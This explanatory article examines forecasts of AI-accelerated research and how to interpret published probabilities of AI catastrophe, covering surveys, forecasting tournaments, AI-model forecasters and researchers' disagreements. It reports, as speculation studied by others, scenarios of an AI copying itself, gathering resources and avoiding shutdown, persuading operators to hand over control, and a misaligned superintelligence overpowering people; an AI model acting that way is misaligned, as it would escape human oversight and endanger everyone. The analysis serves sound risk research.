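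The forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define roughly as the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. The post's full title, which continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits this condition.

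They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste" (judgement about which experiments to run) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
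| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the six results fall in 2027, but they aren't all independent. Several rely on data from one company, and the last takes METR's estimate as its starting point. That last method gave a later date when it included the further condition that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May 2026.

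Lifland and colleagues said the report had greatly surprised them. In August, even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. They looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. They also warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made errors, though they doubted any would change the overall picture.

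If a model gave a result such a low probability, there is reason to doubt both the model and the result. Suppose the 4% was a reasonable starting point, and that an investigation like METR's would produce a figure this high 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 20% of the time if it were smaller. The odds that the speed-up is real would then rise from 4:96 to 16:96, a probability of only 14%. The forecasters could reply, perhaps rightly, that their old model never deserved that much trust, but keeping only the runs that match 1.7 still treats an uncertain estimate as certain.

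The 1.7 figure is also sensitive to its inputs. If total progress became 1.4 times as fast, and AI caused half of the increase, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.2 times. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

The forecasters are right, though, that even a modest speed-up in overall progress would take a large increase in researchers' output. Progress also depends on computing power, so making every researcher 1.7 times as productive would make progress less than 1.7 times as fast. If progress grew with the square root of researchers' output, for example, that output would have to nearly triple to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

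### How others read the evidence

Kokotajlo wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the situation grim but was surprised mainly that others were surprised. He wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He also quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that the acceleration is clear only when the chart includes unreleased models.

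LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the same chart several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and read it more cautiously. A one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the data quite well. A jump from a new, larger type of model needn't recur, so this reading implies slower progress than a line through all the points, though still a real acceleration.

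Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as the explanation. Companies also spend money on staff, data and computing power for experiments. If those inputs explain most of the gain, AI's share is well below 80%, and progress could slow when budgets stop growing so fast.

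In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Ben Lorica noted the redactions and the wide range of estimates but still considered the central finding significant. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it may soon double its pace of progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research and that the size of the effect is hard to determine, but argued that publishing the causes could show others how to go faster. The redactions may be justified, but they give the public less reason to believe the 80% figure.

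Naam's short real-world tasks and METR's twofold speed-up are compatible, because an AI that reliably does 16-minute jobs can save a researcher days of coding and still be unable to run the research. The 2027 forecast depends on AI going from helping researchers to replacing them. To judge whether that will happen, it would help to know how often AI chooses a research direction that proves better than the one people would have chosen, and how much progress slows when people stop checking its work.

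### From faster research to catastrophe

METR separates the speed of research from the level of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

If the trends hold, they help estimate when the preconditions of a scenario such as *AI 2027* might be met, especially automated AI research. They can't show that AI systems would want to take power, would attempt it, or would succeed against people trying to stop them. Time horizon doesn't measure a model's aims, so two systems with the same score could behave very differently given the chance to do harm.

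In the worked estimate of the virus story, trend data mainly inform the first input, the probability that a capable enough AI exists by 2040. Raising that input to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would only double the result, from 2.1% to 4.2%. The claim that faster progress would also leave developers too little time to find harmful aims needs separate evidence about how long testing for them takes and whether companies would wait for it.

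## Reading published probabilities of catastrophe

People who warn about AI rarely publish an estimate for every step of a catastrophe. Most give one number for the whole story, and the same number can stand for very different claims. Here are five uses of "10%":

- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a P(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", as the economist Tim Harford reported in the Financial Times. Hinton added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.
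- In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.
- In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, provided that AI progress up to 2030 is rapid.
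- In a study of 272 experts, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Financial losses of $100 billion were enough to count as one.

Before comparing two published probabilities of catastrophe, a reader needs to know which event each one describes, by what date, and under what conditions. The reader then needs to know who gave each number and how they reached it.

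### The event and the date

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri and 187 co-authors, 2026) reported a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which people answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% risk that, within five years, AI would become dangerously capable with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". A reader will picture millions of deaths, but a purely financial disaster would also have counted. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers also warned against combining the 24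 figures into one, because the risks overlap.

Forecasting specialists can also change the event when they repeat someone else's estimate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) credits Dario Amodei with a 25% estimate for human extinction within the next few decades. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes less severe than extinction.

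Different time spans cause a similar problem. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. That is about a third of Hubinger's figure, but it covers 78 years rather than ten. If the risk stays the same from year to year, 3% over 78 years is about 0.4% per decade, roughly 25 times lower than Hubinger's figure. But the risk may not be constant. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may think that most of this century's danger falls in the next ten years.

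### Conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026 it asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert answered:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
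|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The 10% risk applies only to the rapid scenario, so quoting it alone leaves out how likely that scenario is. If these were the only two scenarios and the rapid one had a 30% chance, the risk by 2100 would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%.

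Some published probabilities depend on a condition that is easy to miss. The median expert in the same survey gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts also gave a 50% chance of such an event by 2035, but only assuming that one happens at all. The unconditional chance by 2035 is therefore roughly half of 62%, or 31%.

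Forecasts also differ in whether they assume people will respond to the danger. The experts in the Delphi study put 18 risks above 10% if companies and governments carry on as they are, but only five if companies and governments take reasonable, cost-effective precautions. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raised a harder problem. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equally clear baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of making a product people will buy.

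### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and gave different groups different versions of the question about catastrophe. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance of the same outcome arising from people's inability to control AI. The researchers gave the narrower event the higher probability, as the forecasters in Istanbul did. A third group, asked about the first event happening within 100 years, also gave a median of 5%.

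The averages were about 16% for the first version and 19% for the second, much higher than the medians, because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. A journalist could truthfully report 5%, 10%, 16% or 19% from the same survey.

Wording also affects the dates researchers give. They put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the year was 2116. The format of the answer also matters. In a Forecasting Research Institute experiment with members of the public, the typical estimate of extinction risk fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million when people first saw examples of rare events and answered in odds. Many people apparently use "1%" or "5%" to mean "very unlikely", so it is hard to tell from such figures whether they mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

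Another weakness of the AI Impacts survey is that only about 15% of the researchers it contacted took part. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of those who answered put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. If the figure is 40%, they make up 6% of everyone contacted. The true share among everyone contacted could then be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others agree, to 91%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is believable, but we can't tell from the answers alone where in that range the share falls. Researchers who are worried about AI may be more likely to respond, but so may those who are enthusiastic about it. Persuading a random sample of the people who didn't reply to answer one or two questions would help more than inviting ten times as many people, which wouldn't fix the problem.

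### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked a small group to work hard at the question for months. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then worked in mixed teams, and finally examined another team's work.

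Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the people who made them, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that participants who can't know what the others will say do best by working out the true answer and expecting the others to do the same. In tests on questions such as the effect of Covid-19 policies, the method did as well as ordinary scoring.

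The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. The AI experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Participants could earn money by persuading others, yet few changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the tournament's report. In a later study by the institute, worried and sceptical forecasters spent weeks examining each other's arguments and also changed their views very little.

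By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts. The superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. For example, both groups had given AI systems less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as they did, in July 2025.

These errors are a reason to raise the extinction figures somewhat, but it's hard to say by how much, because faster progress mainly affects the first step of most scenarios. When the superforecasters assumed that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction, to above 1.5%. That is still half of what the AI experts gave without that assumption, so the two groups must also disagree about what happens after such systems exist.

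### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO), a website on which four leading AI models forecast disasters. According to the site, each model searches the web every week and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

On 10 September the models' forecast was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Less than two weeks later, Harford gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as under 5%. These forecasts can change weekly, so a published figure is hard to interpret without its date.

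AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, such as incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, may be its more useful feature. Harford mentions thresholds as low as a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Disasters that small may happen often enough for people to count. Suppose AIRO gave a 10% chance to each of 20 unrelated incidents and six of them happened. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect two, and would see six or more only about 1% of the time. Readers would then have good reason to think AIRO's figures for such incidents were too low, and some reason to distrust its figures for larger ones.

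People disagree about how well small losses predict large ones. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend line would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI, not the future systems people fear. This objection weakens the case for extrapolating from small losses to extinction, but AIRO's forecasts of small losses can still be tested in the ordinary way, against what happens.

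The models also aren't an independent check on the human forecasters. They search the web before answering, so they can find the surveys and personal estimates discussed here and may drift toward them. Their forecasts about what happens *if* AI improves quickly need particular caution. When each model assumed that AI progress over six months would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%. But Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The specialists he spoke to thought the models were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

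### The figures side by side

The rows below run from the broadest or vaguest events to the most severe.

| Source | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, 2026 | 272 experts | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from one kind of risk | 2030 | More than 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Amodei, 2025 | One person | Things go "really, really badly" | Unclear | 25% |
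| Hinton, 2026 | One person | "Doom", not defined | None | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| LEAP, 2026 | Median expert | AI causes more than 10% of people to die within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | Median of four AI models | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Median AI researcher | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
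| 2022 tournament | Median superforecaster | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 tournament | Median AI expert | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | One person | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |

Two comparisons are fairly safe. The tournament's two groups answered the same question. LEAP and AIRO asked nearly the same question as each other, and the models gave more than twice the experts' probability. Most other pairs of estimates are for different events. For instance, LEAP's 5% is higher than the tournament experts' 3%, but that doesn't show that experts have become more worried since 2022, because LEAP's figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity and the tournament's is for extinction. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so more than 7 billion would survive.

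### Why nobody can check these numbers directly

Suppose one forecaster gives a type of disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 3%. To find out who is right, we could count how often it happens in a large number of independent, comparable cases. Say we want a test that wrongly rejects a true rate of 1% no more than 5% of the time, and that detects a true rate of 3% at least 80% of the time. The number of cases needed is roughly:

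n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 240

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. An exact calculation gives about 260 cases instead of 240. In 240 cases we would expect two or three disasters at the lower rate and about seven at the higher one, and chance can easily hide a difference that small. For AI catastrophe we have only one case, one world over one century, and if it ended in extinction, no one would be left to count it.

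*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses a thought experiment to show how little forecasters' records on other questions reveal about their skill at forecasting rare events. Two forecasters know the exact probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The first reports the exact probabilities. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Under the Brier score, a common rule for scoring forecasts, it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better. Under the logarithmic score, another common rule, it would take about a hundred million.

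Those numbers are so large because the questions mix rare events with common ones, and the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. If every event had a true chance of one in a thousand, 500 questions would produce half an event on average, while the second forecaster's 1% implies five. A tournament of only rare events could therefore show that someone who habitually says 1% is estimating too high. But it would test them on events like floods or bank failures, and the same person might judge AI better or worse.

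Superforecasters' skill has also been measured over short periods. A 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that they could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The year 2100 is more than 70 years away. AI systems have now matched superforecasters on the institute's question set, and one won a major forecasting contest in September 2026, but both tests also used short-range questions.

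Some skills should carry over, such as starting from a base rate and reading a question's definition closely, but good forecasters seem to do unusually badly on AI. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Among other examples, he cites the 5% chance they gave in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, that year. Repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence of a shared error than a single miss at 5%, which proves little. Alexander notes, however, that some specialists deny there is a problem.

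### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in 2024 and republished it in 2026, when P(doom) had become a common topic in the news. They argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to guide policy, though they don't oppose forecasting, and Narayanan advises LEAP. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine. A law against releasing AI models openly, for example, would heavily burden some companies and users. If the reason for the law is a 10% risk, someone has to be able to explain where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are only three ways to do that.

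One way to estimate a probability is to generalize from past cases, as an insurer does with records of similar drivers. Some argue that extinction from AI has no suitable reference class.

The second is deduction from a trusted model, which works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming around the world. No such model exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI will need by comparing it with the human brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people would lose control of AGI.

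That leaves subjective judgement, which requires the public to trust the forecaster. Participants in the 2022 tournament wrote long explanations of their forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor found ordinary speculation in them. Some suggested that an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control. Others thought it might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. A proven record could make up for weak explanations, but for the reasons above, nobody has one for events like this.

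They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Published medians may also anchor the next round of estimates, especially under reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other people's answers. Looking up the previous answers may be the best way to do that.

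They also argue that the logarithmic score encourages forecasters who are unsure of a probability to choose the higher end of their range, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that happens. This argument is weaker than the others. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% does best under the score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That is close to the top of the range on a logarithmic scale, but it is also the right figure to use for a bet, so it isn't clearly a bias.

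Narayanan and Kapoor say there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they leave them out because they argue that people who want restrictive laws must carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for legislators, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether 3% is too high or too low. The tournament's errors on AI progress suggest one way it could be too low.

### What people use the numbers for

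Harford questions why people give these numbers at all. Predictions can serve as small talk, attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early American economic forecaster, tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. His method didn't work especially well, but he succeeded by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true.

Harford also retells a story from *Prophecy* (2026), a book by the philosopher Carissa Véliz. An astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France predicted that a lady would die within a week, and she did. The king decided to have the astrologer executed, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, which saved his life. The story is a warning that a prophecy may be a bid for power rather than an attempt to describe the future.

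Hubinger might want attention for the problem and still be right about the risk, since a motive doesn't make a forecast wrong. But motives matter more when nobody can check the number, because readers have little else to judge it by. Motives can also bias a forecast in either direction, because an AI company has reasons to call its products safe and reasons to call them powerful.

Harford also worries that even an accurate forecast may answer the wrong question. A mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast total demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government couldn't learn from a correct P(doom) of 4% whether to worry most about viruses, hacking or automated research. Harford asks whether exchanging such figures starts serious conversations about AI or helps people avoid them.

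### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that people who refuse to give a number still make a judgement about the risk. A government that lets companies release powerful models without testing them is acting as if the risk were small compared with the benefits, even if it never states a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also make such a judgement when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader asked how they could know this if the risk can't be estimated. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, they said this was about a thousand times too high for that label, which puts the limit for a "techno-optimist" near 0.015%. That limit isn't their own estimate of the risk, but readers can learn far more about their view from it than from the word "speculative".

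Numbers also show disagreement that words would hide. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts could all have agreed that extinction from AI is "unlikely but worth taking seriously", despite the eightfold gap between the two groups' probabilities. LEAP's conditional questions also show that part of the worry depends on how fast AI improves, which people can observe over the next few years.

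Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered the essay in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that probabilities complement scenarios and verbal predictions, and that they make people accountable because others can see who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view on AI progress, favouring forecasts of milestones and economic effects as long as the definitions are sound. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined a match as good results in graduate-level exams, which they think are weak evidence of AI's wider effects.

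These replies make a good case for stating a number, but they don't show that a law could be based on it. A figure such as 3% can honestly summarise what one group thinks and be a useful starting point for debate, even though nobody can show that 0.3% or 30% would be wrong.

### Separating ignorance from chance

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks part of the trouble comes from forcing two kinds of uncertainty into one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You can't be sure what you will roll, partly because the roll is random and partly because you don't know what is on the other three sides.

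You have seen three of the six sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for a star therefore has a strength of 1/6, or 17%, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, because only two are certainly blank. Lohn calls this 4/6, or 67%, Plausibility, meaning how much remains possible after subtracting the evidence against a star. It is an exact number, unlike the everyday judgement that a story is plausible. If you had to state a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

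For AI, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates the probability as *C* / (*C* + *N*). Two experts who both say "25%" could then mean quite different things:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who claims to know everything relevant | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
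| Expert who claims to know almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

More research might change the second expert's mind completely but should hardly affect the first. Two people can also have equally strong evidence for catastrophe and give very different probabilities. In a study Lohn uses as an example, a sceptical group gave 0.1% and a worried group 25%, but both could have a Belief of 0.05%. The sceptics would then have strong evidence *against* catastrophe (*N* = 49.95%), while the worried group would have almost none (*N* = 0.15%). In that case they should discuss the reasons for expecting safety instead of arguing about the routes to disaster.

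Lohn also shows how to combine two experts' estimates. Suppose an analyst trusts each expert only 30% and treats the other 70% as ignorance. The first expert then has *C* = 4.5% and *N* = 25.5%, and the second has *C* = 6% and *N* = 24%.

1. Add up the ways in which the evidence points to catastrophe. Both experts do (0.045 × 0.06), or one does while the other is ignorant (0.045 × 0.7 and 0.7 × 0.06). The total is 7.6%.
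2. Do the same for no catastrophe, which gives 40.8%.
3. Multiply their ignorance, 0.7 × 0.7, which gives 49%.
4. The remaining 2.6% is conflict, where one expert points to catastrophe and the other to safety. One method, Yager's rule, adds this to ignorance and makes it 51.6%.

The combined Belief is 7.6% and the Plausibility is 59%. Belief is higher than either expert's because the method treats them as two independent witnesses. If they had only read the same articles, the method would count the same evidence twice. Lohn recommends a different method for such cases, which works roughly like an average and gives 5.2%.

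The choice of method can greatly change the result. If the two experts said 15% and 20% and claimed no ignorance, another standard method, Dempster's rule, would combine their answers into 4.2%, because each expert mostly testifies that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn acknowledges that such methods can produce strange results. The conversion to a probability can also give odd results. An expert with 0.1% certainty of catastrophe, none against it and 99.9% ignorance would get a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0), or 100%. Lohn also admits that these inputs are no easier to check than ordinary probabilities. A Plausibility of 99.7% could easily mislead the public as well, because people readily hear "can" as "probably will".

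His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the arithmetic, is that policymakers should keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. If Hubinger answered that he has a good deal of evidence that AI will kill everyone within a decade, people could ask to see it. If he answered that he mainly lacks evidence that it won't, it would be more useful to look for tests that could supply some.

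## Where researchers disagree about doom-oriented views

If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 50%, they may disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, what it would do, or how well people would respond. The labels "sceptic" and "doomer" don't identify which of these they disagree about. It is more useful to look for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute.

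### Two studies of why people disagree

In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to look for the cruxes of their disagreement. The worried participants were subject experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over about two months of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

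The participants also wrote forecasting questions that would have answers by 2030, and estimated how much each answer would change their views. One of the most promising questions was whether independent testers would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

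The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do enormous harm. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so we can't tell from it how common these views are.

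In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the public debate through interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, without involving the debaters. They used several language models to break the interviews down into conclusions and the premises behind them, and to sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers. In 82% of 9,182 pairs, one person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships.

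Researchers who disagree about existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and causal claims. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks people can manage the risks, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence. They agree about what AI can do today, and both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

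The psychologist Steven Pinker once complained that people who fear AI throw in "one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). Across all the podcast's topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, so if long chains of premises are a weakness, they weaken optimistic arguments almost as much.

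These results depend on how accurately the models interpreted the speakers, because 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Two people checked the output for a sample of thirty speakers. The 9,182 pairs also reuse the same 193 conclusions, so they are far from independent.

Some experts may not know the arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Carlsmith's point that power and resources help with almost any aim. The least worried experts knew least about such ideas. Understanding the argument may make people worry, or the people who read it may be those who were already worried.

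### Whether intelligence brings power

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the most extreme position. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They say that developers can't choose what a system ends up wanting, and that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would find ways to achieve them that people couldn't foresee or stop. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill us, but wishes the book had spelled out and defended its other premises.

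In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that the danger depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, so they think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. On this view, a highly intelligent system with no money, access or authority isn't very dangerous.

Pinker made a related objection in a September 2026 open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a public debate. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report, Pinker declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport. He argued in the letter that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

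Alexander replied that each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word. Different abilities also tend to improve together. In a study he cited, a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He also mentioned a 2017 joke paper that "proves" no machine can be larger than a human because size has no single definition. A snake can be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a cruise ship is clearly bigger than both.

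The AI Futures Project had used the same joke against Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It added that people can argue about whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone predicting what Mozart and the shrew would do needs to know that.

Alexander is right that "more intelligent" means something, but higher benchmark scores do little to answer Pinker's point about experiments. A drug trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, however clever the researcher is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed.

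The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If AI systems learned at least as much from each hour of experience as people do, the delays would shrink. This is a reasonable reply for skills a learner can practise, although teenagers have already spent many years seeing and moving. It is less convincing for facts nobody knows yet, such as whether a new virus would spread. How much power intelligence brings therefore depends on the scenario, because hacking and persuasion need few slow experiments, while building an untested weapon may need many.

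### How quickly people hand things over to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are costly. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. They also cite a study from August 2024, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

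The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Chatbots spread quickly because a doctor can start using one without asking the hospital. The group also argues that its scenario requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI.

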